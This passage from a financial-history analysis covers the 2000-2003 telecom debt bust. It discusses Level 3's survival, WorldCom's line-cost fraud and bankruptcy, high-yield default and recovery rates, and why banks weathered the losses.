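The swaps can't have caused most of the cash shortage, because the company had spent the money on cables, acquisitions and interest. But the swaps did make the company look healthier than it was, which probably delayed the cuts it needed.

### How Level 3 got through

Level 3 raised about $5.5 billion on February 29, 2000, ten days before the Nasdaq peaked. It raised $2.4 billion by selling new shares and the rest by selling bonds, most of them due in 2008 or 2010. "At the time, people looked at us like we were nuts," a Level 3 manager told eWeek later, when the company still had $5 billion.

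Level 3 needed the money because its business did badly. It had promised $2.5 billion of revenue for 2001 and took in $1.5 billion. In the autumn, a Merrill Lynch analyst noted that its number of customers had fallen 24% in one quarter, according to Light Reading's *Level 3 Earnings Disappoint*. Level 3 estimated that up to a quarter of its recurring revenue came from financially weak customers, and expected to lose about 80% of them within six months.

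Level 3's position changed because construction ended. Capital spending fell from $5.6 billion in 2000 to $2.3 billion in 2001, and for 2002 the company expected to need only about $200 million, plus whatever it cost to connect new customers. In January 2002 it gave away its Asian business because this would save about $300 million of future spending. The debt outstanding at the end of 2001 required about $400 million a year in cash interest. With an operating loss of $192 million before restructuring costs, and no lump sums from customers, its $1.5 billion of cash would have lasted almost two years. If it had kept building at the 2001 rate, the cash would have lasted six months.

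#### Buying back debt

By 2001 investors had so little faith in Level 3 that its bonds traded far below face value. In September the company offered to buy some of them back and let holders name their price within a range. By late October it had retired about $1.7 billion of debt for $731 million, including accrued interest. Holders of its largest bond issue received 45 cents on the dollar, and holders of convertible notes received 22 cents. In separate deals, it exchanged $194 million of convertible notes for shares worth $72 million.

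These transactions cut yearly cash interest by about $160 million and removed nearly $2 billion of debt that Level 3 would otherwise have had to refinance. But they used almost a third of its cash. On the assumptions above, keeping the $731 million and paying the extra interest would have given it about 28 months of runway instead of 23. Light Reading's *Is Level 3 Next?* criticized the buybacks in early 2002 because the company had paid for some of them by selling investments and borrowing more.

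#### A covenant met by selling software

Level 3's banks were a more immediate danger than its bondholders. It had borrowed $1.1 billion from them and could draw another $650 million if its revenue kept growing. The loan covenant required at least $1.5 billion of cash revenue over the four quarters to March 2002, rising to $2.3 billion by the end of that year and $4.75 billion by the end of 2004. On January 29, 2002, the day after Global Crossing's filing, Level 3 warned that it might violate the covenant by the end of June. The banks could then have demanded repayment of the $1.1 billion, which was equal to three-quarters of Level 3's cash.

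In March Level 3 bought CorpSoft, which resold business software for Microsoft and others. CorpSoft had revenue of about $1.1 billion but EBITDA of only $18 million, so it added little to Level 3's ability to pay its debts. But its sales counted toward the covenant, and Level 3 now expected to comply until the second half of 2003. Level 3 gave other reasons for the purchase, such as the prospect of delivering software over its network. A company could satisfy a revenue covenant, like the EBITDA test at Global Crossing, without becoming any safer.

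#### The July 2002 investment

Level 3's cash, excluding securities, fell from $1,297 million to $1,110 million in the first three months of 2002, according to Level 3 Communications (2002). In July three investors bought $500 million of its convertible notes, which paid 9% interest and fell due in 2012. Longleaf Partners, a group of mutual funds, bought $300 million, and Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Legg Mason bought $100 million each.

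At the burn rate estimated above, $500 million was enough for about seven months. It probably mattered more as a signal to other investors and customers that Buffett expected the company to survive. Level 3 may also have had better access to Buffett than most companies did, because its chairman, Walter Scott, was a director of Berkshire.

#### What shareholders lost

Level 3 was not a good investment, even though it survived. Its stock market value fell from $28 billion at the start of 2000 to about $1 billion in March 2002, on Cleland's figures. That was a 96% loss for its shareholders, at a time when Global Crossing's shareholders had lost everything. Buyers of Level 3's February 2000 convertible notes could exchange them for shares at about $135 each, but two years later the company was giving shares to its creditors at a little over $4. Bondholders who accepted the buyback offer also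 took a large loss. Those who refused it kept their full claim, and Level 3 never defaulted. In 2011 it bought the reorganized Global Crossing.

### How much cash and repayment dates explain

Level 3 seems to have survived because it had more cash. During 2001 it used $2.5 billion, or about $1.8 billion excluding the buyback. If Level 3 had started the year with the $1.5 billion that Global Crossing had at the end of 2000, it would have run out in about ten months, even though it cut construction by more than half and borrowed more from its banks. With less cash, it might have cut construction sooner, but that would have left it with an unfinished network, which earns little.

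It is less clear that more cash would have saved Global Crossing. An extra $2.5 billion, the gap between the two companies' reserves at the end of 2000, would have lasted only about five months at its planned rate of spending. To gain much more time, it would also have had to stop building, and in mid-2001 it already owed $942 million for construction. If it had paid those bills, built nothing more and sold no more capacity in advance, its cash would have lasted about eight months from the end of June, or more than two years with the extra $2.5 billion. Level 3 had both a larger reserve and a nearly finished network.

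Level 3 needed late repayment dates to survive. If even a third of its debt had fallen due in 2002, it would have had to find $2 billion when its bonds were trading at about half their face value. But Global Crossing failed with repayment dates nearly as late, and Exodus failed with no bonds due before 2006. Most telecom bonds of the boom ran for seven to ten years, so the companies that failed and the few that survived had similar repayment schedules. These cases are therefore little help in judging how much later dates improve a company's chances. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar companies, some of which happened to owe large repayments in 2001 or 2002.

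Two companies are also too few to separate the effect of cash from the effects of their other differences. Level 3 could sell $563 million of shares it owned in other telephone companies. Global Crossing ran undersea cables and served many more countries, and doubts about its accounts may have put off investors who could have rescued it. In March 2002, before the July investment, Cleland still listed Level 3 in what he called the "insolvency zone". His list also included WorldCom, which went bankrupt four months later.

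## WorldCom and the loss of investment-grade credit

WorldCom, the other company on Cleland's list, already had millions of customers. It was the second-largest long-distance phone company in the United States, with revenue of $35 billion in 2001 and positive EBITDA. It also had investment-grade ratings, meaning the rating agencies thought default unlikely. On July 21, 2002, it filed for Chapter 11 with about $30.7 billion of debt, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Less than four weeks earlier, it had admitted overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion.

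### Growth paid for with shares

Bernard Ebbers started the business in Mississippi in 1983 and expanded it by buying other phone companies, often with its own shares. This strategy worked as long as the share price kept rising, which it did from about $8 in January 1994 to $48 in September 1999. In 1998 WorldCom bought MCI, which had more than two and a half times its revenue, for 1.13 billion shares and $7 billion in cash. *Report of Investigation* (2003), by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, who joined the board after the fraud came to light, traces the fraud to this strategy.

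In October 1999 WorldCom agreed to buy Sprint, the next-largest long-distance company. The Justice Department objected, and the companies gave up the merger in July 2000. WorldCom could no longer grow by buying large rivals, and its share price was falling.

WorldCom's debt kept growing, from $18.1 billion at the end of 1999 to about $30.2 billion at the end of 2001. About $3 billion of the increase came with Intermedia, a smaller phone company it bought in July 2001. Most of the rest paid for its network. According to WorldCom's restated *Form 10-K*, capital spending exceeded cash from operations by $7.5 billion in 2000 and $3.7 billion in 2001.

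### The bond sale of May 2001

In May 2001 WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds. District judge Cote called it the largest public debt offering in American history (*In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2004). Weaker telecom companies had been struggling to borrow for almost a year, but WorldCom still had its investment-grade ratings. It paid average interest of about 7.6%, or $900 million a year, whereas Exodus had paid 11.625% the previous summer. Only $1.5 billion of the bonds fell due before 2008.

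In February, three of the banks that sold the bonds, Bank of America, J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank, had privately lowered their internal ratings of WorldCom. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had also publicly cut its long-term debt to BBB+, three steps above junk (another name for high-yield debt). But WorldCom let banks help sell the bonds only if they also committed money to its new credit lines, and a bank that committed $800 million got a leading role.

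J.P. Morgan then bought $150 million of protection through a *credit default swap*, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and tried to hide this from WorldCom. Bank of America employees who favored taking part in the credit line wrote "No funding anticipated", meaning that WorldCom would probably never use it. WorldCom therefore looked safe partly because of commitments from banks that did not expect to lend the money.

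Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, told the banks that half of the bond money would repay short-term borrowing, retire other debt and cover part of the company's cash shortfall. In the second half of 2001, WorldCom repaid or bought back about $4.2 billion of older debt. The new bondholders had taken over risk from earlier lenders, much as Siemens took over risk from Lucent at Winstar.

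### How the fraud worked

WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks. It had relied on the same traffic forecasts as Global Crossing and Level 3 and signed long leases for extra capacity, so it had to pay for lines it barely used. Its line costs typically exceeded 50% of revenue, but it wanted to report about 42%.

At first WorldCom used reserves to reduce its reported line costs. A company that expects a bill can record the cost early and set up a reserve for it. If the bill is smaller than expected, the company can cancel the excess and report lower costs. WorldCom cancelled reserves without good reason, which, together with similar adjustments, cut its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. By the end of 2000 it had little left to cancel. The Register (2002) reported the bankruptcy examiner's finding that buying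 Sprint would have replenished the reserves.

From the first quarter of 2001, Sullivan had accountants record part of the line costs as long-lived assets, as if WorldCom had bought equipment. If WorldCom paid another carrier $100 million in March to use its lines, proper accounting would reduce that quarter's EBITDA by $100 million. Recording the payment as an asset would not change the cash spent, but it would reduce profits gradually through depreciation and would never reduce EBITDA, which excludes depreciation.

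WorldCom treated about $3.5 billion of line costs this way over five quarters. Beresford and colleagues found no analysis supporting the amounts, and the only consistent result was that reported line costs stayed at about 42% of revenue. WorldCom made the first entries, for $544 million, days before it published its results in April 2001, and it used those results to sell the bonds in May.

The one clue outsiders had was that Sprint's line costs averaged over 49% of revenue during this period, about seven percentage points more than WorldCom reported. That gap equals about $2.5 billion of WorldCom's 2001 revenue, close to the $2.8 billion of line costs that it recorded as assets that year. But WorldCom had long told investors that its acquisitions made its network cheaper to run, so investors had an innocent explanation for the difference.

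Ebbers also had a personal reason to support the share price. He had borrowed heavily against his own shares to buy assets including a ranch, timberland and a yacht builder. When the share price fell, his banks demanded more collateral, and WorldCom lent him money so that he would not have to sell his shares.

### The effect on interest coverage in 2001

The first column below comes from WorldCom's March 2002 annual report. The second corrects only the line costs. The third uses the restated accounts of 2004, which correct many other errors and add Embratel, a Brazilian phone company that WorldCom controlled but had left out.

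| 2001, $ million | As reported | Line costs corrected | Fully restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35,179 | 35,179 | 37,668 |
| Operating costs before depreciation | 25,785 | 28,718 | 32,052 |
| EBITDA | 9,394 | 6,461 | 5,616 |
| Interest | 1,533 | 1,533 | 2,099 |
| Interest coverage | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Capital spending | 7,886 | about 5,100 | about 6,500 |
| Left after interest and capital spending | about 0 | about −200 | about −3,000 |

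Correcting the line costs lowers EBITDA by $2.9 billion but barely changes the bottom row, because capital spending falls by nearly the same amount. An investor who subtracted capital spending from EBITDA would have avoided most of this deception. The full restatement shows a much larger cash shortage, partly because WorldCom had also recorded some interest and labor as assets.

The 2000 figures available to buyers of the May 2001 bonds were even more misleading. WorldCom had reported EBITDA of $13.0 billion and interest coverage of about 13, but the restated figures are $7.0 billion and 5.4. Even the false accounts for 2001, published later, showed coverage falling by more than half that year, so the fraud hid WorldCom's weakness more than its decline.

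### How the downgrades closed off borrowing

In March 2002 WorldCom said it had $9.4 billion available, made up of $1.4 billion in cash and $8 billion in unused bank credit lines. Most of that credit would soon expire:

| Credit line | When it ended |
|---|---|
| $3.75 billion | June 30, 2002; WorldCom did not plan to replace it |
| $2.65 billion | Early June 2002, unless the banks renewed it |
| $1.6 billion | June 2006 |

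WorldCom also raised cash by selling its customers' unpaid bills to banks, and had received $2 billion this way by the end of 2001. The program would end if both Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated WorldCom below investment grade, which management thought unlikely.

The rating agencies began downgrading WorldCom in late April, around the time the board forced Ebbers out, and its bonds became junk on May 9. WorldCom needed a waiver to keep its program for selling customers' unpaid bills. The banks renewed the program on May 23 but limited their advances to $1.5 billion. WorldCom also drew on its bank credit that month, while it still could. Converting the $2.65 billion credit line into a loan would give it at most another year to repay.

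Losing an investment-grade rating makes it harder for a company to raise new money. It does not make existing bonds fall due, and WorldCom's bonds had no clause that would have done so. Many investors can hold only investment-grade bonds, so a downgraded company has to turn to the high-yield market, which was too small for WorldCom. WorldCom's debt equaled about a quarter of the $116 billion that all the weaker US telecom providers together had owed at the end of 2000, and by then those companies could hardly borrow.

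Higher interest rates would also have made the debt harder to service. If WorldCom had refinanced all $30.2 billion at 12%, a typical rate for weak telecom companies, its annual interest would have been about $3.6 billion. Its 2002 EBITDA was $4.0 billion, so its interest coverage would have been 1.1. A downgrade can therefore help bring about the default that the rating agency is warning about, although WorldCom's fixed-rate bonds would have delayed this effect for years.

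### From disclosure to default

WorldCom's internal auditors found the false entries during a review of capital spending that began in May. On June 24, Arthur Andersen, the company's former auditor, told WorldCom that nobody could rely on the audit of its 2001 accounts. The next day, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs to asset accounts. It said that it did not expect the restatement to affect its cash, and that none of its debt fell due in the next two quarters.

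Three days later the banks ended the program for selling customer bills and began keeping customers' payments to get their money back. WorldCom lost a source of new cash and some of the cash from its sales.

The disclosure also undermined WorldCom's remaining bank credit. A covenant limited its debt to 68% of its total book capitalization, which is roughly debt plus equity. With $30.2 billion of debt, it needed at least $14.2 billion of equity, and it had reported $57.9 billion. But its assets included $50.5 billion of goodwill and other intangibles, mostly from acquisitions at boom prices. On the restated figures, its equity was $1.8 billion at the end of 2000 and minus $12.9 billion at the end of 2001, so WorldCom would have been in breach from the day it signed two of the credit agreements in June 2001. The restated figures depend on later estimates of what its assets were worth, but by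 July 2002 no bank could trust the original ones.

With no one willing to lend, WorldCom filed for Chapter 11 on July 21 and stopped paying interest on its $30.7 billion of debt. The default was large enough to raise default rates for the whole bond market. In bankruptcy, WorldCom arranged a new $1.1 billion secured credit line.

### What bondholders received

WorldCom kept operating during the bankruptcy and emerged as MCI in April 2004. Its creditors shared up to $5.7 billion of new notes, most of the new company's shares and some cash, while its shareholders got nothing. In March 2004 Bloomberg News reported that the bonds issued in May 2001 were trading at 35 cents on the dollar. At that price, the $11.9 billion issue was worth about $4.2 billion, a loss of $7.7 billion.

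That was about twice what Exodus's senior noteholders recovered. WorldCom's banks, whose credit lines were unsecured, did worse than Exodus's banks. The banks that had bought customers' bills were repaid in full because they had a claim on specific payments.

Some investors recovered more through the courts. Banks, directors and others paid $6.1 billion to settle claims over WorldCom's securities, according to *Breaking The Banks* (2005). That money came from outside the company, so it does not change the amount repaid from WorldCom's own assets.

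### Fraud or too much debt

The case for blaming the fraud is that WorldCom was still earning enough to pay its interest. Only $172 million of debt was due in 2002, and the company failed within weeks of the disclosure. The restated accounts give these figures, using the interest that WorldCom owed for 2002, including the part it stopped paying:

| $ billion | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
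| EBITDA | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Interest due | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Interest coverage | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Capital spending | 11.7 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Left after interest and capital spending | −6.0 | −3.0 | about 0 |

Interest coverage at Exodus and Winstar was always far below 1.7. If WorldCom had cut its capital spending to $1.7 billion without going bankrupt, it could have paid its interest at least for a while.

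In March 2002, WorldCom planned to spend about $5.8 billion that year. With that budget and the year's actual EBITDA, it would have used about $4.1 billion of cash over the year. It had $1.4 billion in cash, $0.9 billion from selling its stake in News Corporation and $1.6 billion of longer-term bank credit. That gave it a runway of about 11 months, even if it had not disclosed the fraud in June. Drawing the expiring credit lines would have extended the runway, but WorldCom would have had to repay that money by mid-2003. The agencies had also cut its bonds to junk almost seven weeks before anyone outside the company learned of the fraud.

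WorldCom's results in bankruptcy also suggest that it owed too much. Its *Monthly Operating Report* for November 2002 implies EBITDA of $320 million for the month, when it would normally have owed $198 million in interest. The remaining $122 million was about what it later expected to need each month for capital spending, which would have left nothing to repay $30.7 billion of principal. Its revenue was also still falling.

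Bankruptcy probably reduced WorldCom's value, but not by enough to explain the losses. The reorganization plan valued the business at $14.2 billion, or $16.8 billion with the $2.6 billion of cash set aside for claims. If bankruptcy had destroyed 30.5% of its value, the average that Davydenko and colleagues estimated, WorldCom would have been worth about $24 billion beforehand, still over $6 billion less than it owed. The $24 billion estimate is rough because buyers were paying very little for telecom companies at the time.

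The fraud therefore seems to explain why WorldCom failed in July 2002, while its debt explains most of its creditors' losses. The fraud also changed who bore those losses. With honest accounts, WorldCom would probably have had to borrow less in its May 2001 bond sale, or pay more interest, and cut its spending sooner. It might still have defaulted, but the earlier lenders it repaid with the bond money would have borne more of the loss.

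## The default wave of 2000 to 2003 and what lenders recovered

WorldCom went bankrupt at the peak of a wave of defaults across the high-yield market. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, counted 375 companies that defaulted between 2000 and 2002, on bonds with a face value of $191 billion. Just after default, those bonds were worth about a quarter of their face value on average, and telecom bonds were worth less.

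### The order of the failures

| Closed or filed | Company | Main sources of money | Total owed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | Pets.com | Shares | Little |
| March 2001 | eToys | Shares, convertible notes | 0.3 |
| April 2001 | Winstar | Bonds, banks, Lucent | 4.8 |
| July 2001 | Webvan | Shares | 0.1 |
| September 2001 | Exodus | High-yield and convertible bonds | about 3 |
| January 2002 | Global Crossing | Bonds, banks, capacity sales | 14.6 |
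| January 2002 | McLeodUSA, a local phone company | Bonds, banks | 4.4 |
| April 2002 | Williams Communications, a fiber network | Bonds, banks | 7.2 |
| May 2002 | NTL, an owner of British cable networks | Bonds, banks | 14.1 |
| June 2002 | XO, a phone and data carrier for businesses | Bonds, banks | 5.9 |
| June 2002 | Adelphia, a cable television company | Bonds, banks | 17.3 |
| July 2002 | WorldCom | Investment-grade bonds, banks | 46.0 |

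The 2002 amounts are total liabilities from Altman and Bana's list, so they include unpaid bills and other obligations. WorldCom had borrowed $30.7 billion of its $46.0 billion in liabilities. The Exodus figure covers only borrowed money.

The companies failed in roughly the order that their investors stopped funding them. Internet companies could no longer sell shares by the summer of 2000, and many had less than a year of cash. Telecom companies could still sell bonds until the middle of that year. When they no longer could, the weaker ones together had about $31 billion of liquid assets left and kept building, so most of their failures came in 2001. Equipment suppliers replaced part of this funding for a few months.

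The large networks lasted longest because they had businesses to sell and better access to credit. In mid-2001, Global Crossing could still sell its local telephone business and WorldCom could still sell bonds.

XO and McLeodUSA appear late in the table but belong with the carriers that failed in 2001. Both defaulted that year and filed for bankruptcy the next (Altman and Bana, *Defaults & Returns on High Yield Bonds*, 2002). XO's $4.9 billion bond default was among the five largest of 2001 (*Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's*, 2002). Of 339 companies that went bankrupt between 1987 and 2002, 62% defaulted and filed at the same time, without the delay seen at XO and McLeodUSA.

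Repayment dates explain much less of the order of defaults, because most telecom bonds were still years from maturity. Of the 335 high-yield issues that defaulted in 2001, 78% did so within four years of being sold.

### How much defaulted

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, measures the default rate in dollars:

default rate = face value of bonds that default in a year ÷ face value of high-yield bonds outstanding at mid-year

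The amount of bonds outstanding excludes those already in default. Altman's recovery rate is the average market price just after default, weighted by the size of each issue. The 2003 figures below come from *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Bond Market* (Altman and Fanjul, 2004).

| | Outstanding ($ billion) | Defaulted ($ billion) | Default rate | Recovery (cents per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
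| 1998 | 466 | 7.5 | 1.6% | 35.9 |
| 1999 | 567 | 23.5 | 4.1% | 27.9 |
| 2000 | 597 | 30.3 | 5.1% | 26.4 |
| 2001 | 649 | 63.6 | 9.8% | 25.5 |
| 2002 | 757 | 96.9 | 12.8% | 25.3 |
| 2003 | 825 | 38.5 | 4.7% | 45.5 |

Altman and Bana's summary also gives $97.9 billion for 2002, but that does not match their tables.

WorldCom accounted for about $28 billion of the 2002 defaults. Without it, the default rate would have been 9.3%, slightly lower than in 2001. This lower rate is a better guide to how typical high-yield borrowers fared, because WorldCom's bonds became junk only ten weeks before its bankruptcy. Altman and Bana also reported that investment-grade and distressed-debt investors held most of the bonds, and that few ordinary high-yield funds owned them. The rate that includes WorldCom is still needed to add up what lenders lost.

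Telecom defaults were few but very large. In the first three quarters of 2002, 19 telecom companies defaulted on an average of $2.5 billion each. They made up 21% of the companies that defaulted and 57% of the dollar amount in default. Without WorldCom, the other 18 would still have made up about 35% of the dollar amount.

The rating agency Moody's usually counts companies instead of dollars, and by that measure the worst year was 2001. It reported that 10.2% of high-yield issuers worldwide defaulted that year. According to Investment Executive (2002), 253 companies of all ratings defaulted on $110.2 billion of bonds, more than twice the 2000 amount. Fewer but much larger companies defaulted in 2002. Investment Executive (2003) reported that Moody's high-yield default rate fell from 10.6% (a later figure for 2001) to 8.3% in 2002, while its rate by dollar value rose from 18% to 21%.

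Europe's high-yield market was smaller and had a far higher default rate. Altman and Bana put European defaults in 2002 at €17.7 billion out of €43.7 billion outstanding, or 40.5%, and telecom companies accounted for well over 90% of those defaults. Altman's main figures don't include the European defaults.

The default wave ended quickly in 2003. Companies sold $137.4 billion of new high-yield bonds that year, about twice as much as in 2002, and used most of the money to refinance older debt. Borrowers that might have defaulted a year earlier could now refinance. But many of the weakest had already gone bankrupt, so defaults would probably have fallen somewhat even if lenders had stayed cautious.

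### What the bonds were worth

Telecom bonds were worth 16.1 cents on the dollar just after default in 2001 and 16.6 cents in 2002. They made up 52% of defaulted bonds by dollar amount in 2002, and the average for all defaulted bonds was 25.3 cents, which implies about 35 cents for non-telecom bonds. Security also made a large difference, with senior secured bonds averaging 53 cents that year and senior unsecured bonds 22 cents.

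Other estimates for 2001 were lower than Altman's. Moody's put the average recovery at 21 cents on the dollar, about half its 20-year average of 40 cents. The rating agency Fitch calculated that investors recovered $7.6 billion on $51.3 billion of defaulted bonds, or 15 cents on the dollar, according to *Energy defaults contributed to record 2001, agencies say* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2002). Fitch's figure leaves out *fallen angels*, companies that had lost an investment-grade rating.

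These are mostly market prices soon after default, and what creditors eventually received could be quite different. WorldCom's bonds fell to between 12 and 14 cents, but those sold in May 2001 were trading at 35 cents by March 2004. Altman and Fanjul found that defaulted bonds gained about 85% during 2003. An investor who sold immediately therefore often lost much more than one who waited. But waiting did not always help, as Exodus's senior noteholders got 18 cents after four years.

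### Why recoveries were so low

In 1992 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a reason why assets can sell for less than they are worth in a slump. The best buyer for a specialized asset is usually another company in the same industry, because it knows how to use it. If the whole industry is in trouble, that company is short of cash as well. An outsider may have money but will pay less, since it would have to hire people to run the asset and might misjudge its value. In simplified form, the highest price a seller can expect is

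price = the larger of V(out) and the smaller of V(in) and C

where V(in) is the asset's value to another company in the industry, C the most that company can pay, and V(out) the asset's value to an outsider. The borrower in the earlier example owed $800 million. If its network is worth $700 million to a phone company and $200 million to anyone else, what its lenders recover depends on how much a phone company can pay:

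| Most a phone company can pay | Sale price | Recovery, cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $700 million | 87.5 |
| $300 million | $300 million | 37.5 |
| $100 million | $200 million | 25 |

The network is the same in every row. This kind of forced sale at a depressed price is called a *fire sale*.

*Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms* (Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan, 2007) tested the theory on American companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999. Creditors recovered significantly less when the company's industry was in distress. The paper measured recoveries in present value, which treats later payments as worth less than earlier ones.

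That result could simply mean that a distressed industry's assets are worth less because its prospects are poor. To separate the two explanations, they checked whether surviving companies were short of cash and whether other industries could use the assets. Recoveries were lower when the survivors lacked cash, particularly when the assets were also hard to use elsewhere. The combination of distress and specialized assets hurt senior unsecured creditors most. The result held after they allowed for the terms of the debt, the type of company, the state of the economy and the supply of defaulted bonds.

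Their data end before the telecom bust, but telecom companies fit the description closely. Buried fiber is useful only for carrying data, most telecom bonds were unsecured, and nearly every possible buyer had too much debt of its own. IDT's purchase of Winstar looks like a fire sale, since IDT paid $42.5 million for assets that a valuation put at $630 million.

Exodus is a less convincing example. A buyer in a fire sale should get a bargain, but Cable & Wireless kept losing money on its American business after buying Exodus's data centers. The price may have been low because the data centers had too few customers.

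Low demand for the bonds themselves could also have depressed recoveries, because only specialized funds usually buy defaulted debt. Mora (2012), in *What Determines Creditor Recovery Rates*, cites an estimate that in 2000 and 2001 the supply of distressed and defaulted securities was ten times the demand. Altman and Bana fitted a curve to the yearly figures since 1982:

recovery = 0.010 − 0.111 × ln(default rate)

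At a default rate of 12.8%, the curve predicts a recovery of 24 cents, close to the actual 25. It accounts for about two-thirds of the year-to-year variation in recoveries. This does not prove that a glut of bonds caused the low prices, since a weak economy can both increase defaults and reduce what companies are worth.

Some of the problem seems to have been specific to telecom companies and to have begun before the slump. Their bonds recovered an average of only 19 cents on the dollar in 1998, when few companies were defaulting and telecom companies could easily raise money. That average covers only eight issues, but a shortage of buyers or a glut is unlikely to explain it. A network that fails early has few customers, so its lenders can recover little from future earnings. Utilities also own specialized networks, but most have a local monopoly and customers who keep paying. Mora's figures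 for 1970 to 2008 show an average recovery of 58 cents for utilities and 40 cents for communications companies.

Reliance on bonds may also have delayed bankruptcy until companies had little left. Banks monitor borrowers closely and can use covenants to force them into bankruptcy sooner. Carey and Gordy (2007), in *The Bank as Grim Reaper*, found that the share of bank and other private debt in a company's borrowing had a larger effect on total recoveries than all the other factors they tested combined.

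Low recoveries can also make it harder for other companies in the industry to borrow. *Fire-sale channel of industry contagion* finds that lenders charged companies more after low recoveries at their bankrupt competitors, but only on loans made during a wave of bankruptcies in the industry. Higher borrowing costs could then push some surviving companies closer to default.

### Bond losses and dot-com share losses

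Bondholders may have lost more than investors in internet shares, although the collapse of those shares got more attention. Institutional Investor (2003) compared Fitch's total of $216 billion in US high-yield defaults from 2000 to 2002 with an estimated $60 billion that stock market investors lost on dot-coms.

The $60 billion is about 9% of the roughly $670 billion fall in the market value of internet companies. Dot-coms typically sold 10% or less of their shares to the public when they listed. Founders, employees and early investors held most of the rest. They had usually paid far less than the peak price, so much of their loss was paper gains rather than money they had invested.

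The estimate is probably too low, because companies sold more shares later and insiders sold some of theirs. If the public had held 20% of the shares, the same method would give a loss of $134 billion. The $216 billion overstates what bondholders lost, because it is the face value of the bonds. With an average recovery of 25.5 cents on the dollar, the loss would be about $161 billion.

The bond total also includes airlines, retailers and other companies that had little to do with the boom. Altman's figures imply that telecom bondholders alone lost about $71 billion in 2001 and 2002, close to the estimated loss on dot-com shares. Neither number includes losses on telecom shares. BBC News reported that Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan put the fall in all US stock market wealth at $8 trillion. Shareholders as a whole therefore lost far more than bondholders.

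### Why the banks survived

In October 2002, Greenspan said in *Remarks by Chairman Alan Greenspan* (2002) that American banks were still quite healthy, even though corporate borrowers had caused large losses. The main reason seems to be that bondholders had provided much of the riskiest money.

A bank that has $8 of its own capital for every $100 of loans becomes insolvent if it loses more than 8% of them, and its depositors may rush to withdraw their money. If a mutual fund buys $100 of bonds with its investors' money and the bonds fall to $25, the investors lose $75, but the fund does not default because it did not borrow the money. Insurers and pension funds must pay claims and pensions, but their customers usually cannot demand all their money at once.

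Banks did lose money on telecom companies. Each year, US regulators reviewed *syndicated loans*, large loans shared among several lenders. These figures come from the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Summary of Shared National Credit Trends* (2002):

| | 1991 | 1998 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total commitments ($ billion) | 806 | 1,759 | 2,050 | 1,871 |
| Troubled or at risk ($ billion) | 129 | 45 | 193 | 236 |
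| Share troubled or at risk | 16% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Classed as losses ($ billion) | 3.5 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 19.6 |

Telecom and cable companies accounted for 39% of the $19.6 billion of losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Business Loans Up 34%*. That is about $7.6 billion, roughly a tenth of what telecom bondholders had lost. The comparison is rough because regulators expected further losses on other troubled loans. The $19.6 billion was only about 1% of total commitments, and American banks did not bear all of it, because foreign banks and nonbank lenders also held troubled telecom and cable loans (St. Louis Fed, 2002).

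The defaults hurt some lenders more than others. Telecom loans made up 34% of the commercial loans that J.P. Morgan Chase wrote off in the first half of 2002, according to American Banker's *JPM's 'Criticized' Loans Soar in Dismal Report*. But large banks had many other businesses, and low interest rates were bringing them record profits from mortgages and other household lending. Some banks, including those that lent to Exodus, also had collateral and got out early.

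Diversification protected bond investors too. Altman and Bana calculated that defaults cost the high-yield market 10.2% of its face value in 2002, counting both lost principal and half a year of lost interest:

12.8% × (74.7% + 4.7%) = 10.2%

The whole market lost only 1.5% that year, because the other bonds kept paying high interest. A diversified fund lost little, but one concentrated in telecom bonds could lose most of its money.

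### Debt, fraud, recession and weak demand

David Hamilton, who directed default research at Moody's, blamed the slump in credit on slow economic growth, accounting scandals and the large volume of very risky bonds sold in the late 1990s. All three contributed, but the timing and size of the defaults suggest that some mattered more than others.

Fraud explains relatively little of the total. WorldCom and Adelphia accounted for about 19% of the liabilities of large companies that went bankrupt in 2002. Altman and Bana put the share linked to alleged fraud at 24% or more, but they included Global Crossing, which the SEC never accused of fraud. Even without WorldCom, the 2002 default rate was almost six times the 1998 rate. WorldCom also looked risky even on its false accounts. A model that Altman had developed to predict bankruptcies gave it a high-yield rating in early 2002, before the company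 admitted that its earnings were false.

The recession of March to November 2001 came too late to have started the wave, since the default rate had already more than doubled in 1999. The recession probably made things worse for companies outside telecom. Fitch calculated a default rate of 12.9% for 2001, or 5.9% without telecom companies and fallen angels. The lower rate was still several times the 1% to 2% that Altman recorded for the whole market in the mid-1990s, although the two sources count defaults somewhat differently.

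The case against the bonds of the late 1990s is stronger, but easy to overstate. Of the bonds that had defaulted in 2001 by November, 76% were issued from 1997 to 1999, according to figures from the rating agency Standard & Poor's in Treasury & Risk (2001). However, the high-yield market more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, so bonds from those years would have made up a large share of defaults even if they had been no riskier than others. Hamilton said the companies most at risk in 2001 had high leverage and depended on "continued credit access". Exodus and Winstar had both problems.

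Weak demand would have hurt telecom companies however they had raised their money, but debt turned their losses into defaults, and the defaults caused further losses. Davydenko and colleagues estimate that bankruptcy destroys 30.5% of a company's value on average. If telecom bankruptcies did roughly the same damage, bonds that recovered 16.6 cents on the dollar would otherwise have been worth about 24 cents. Fire sales may have made the damage greater than average, but even if bankruptcy destroyed 60% of the companies' value, the bonds would have been worth only about 42 cents without it. On these assumptions, which ignore any secured lenders ahead of the bondholders, most of the loss came from building networks that could not earn back what they cost.

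## CoreWeave and loans secured by chips

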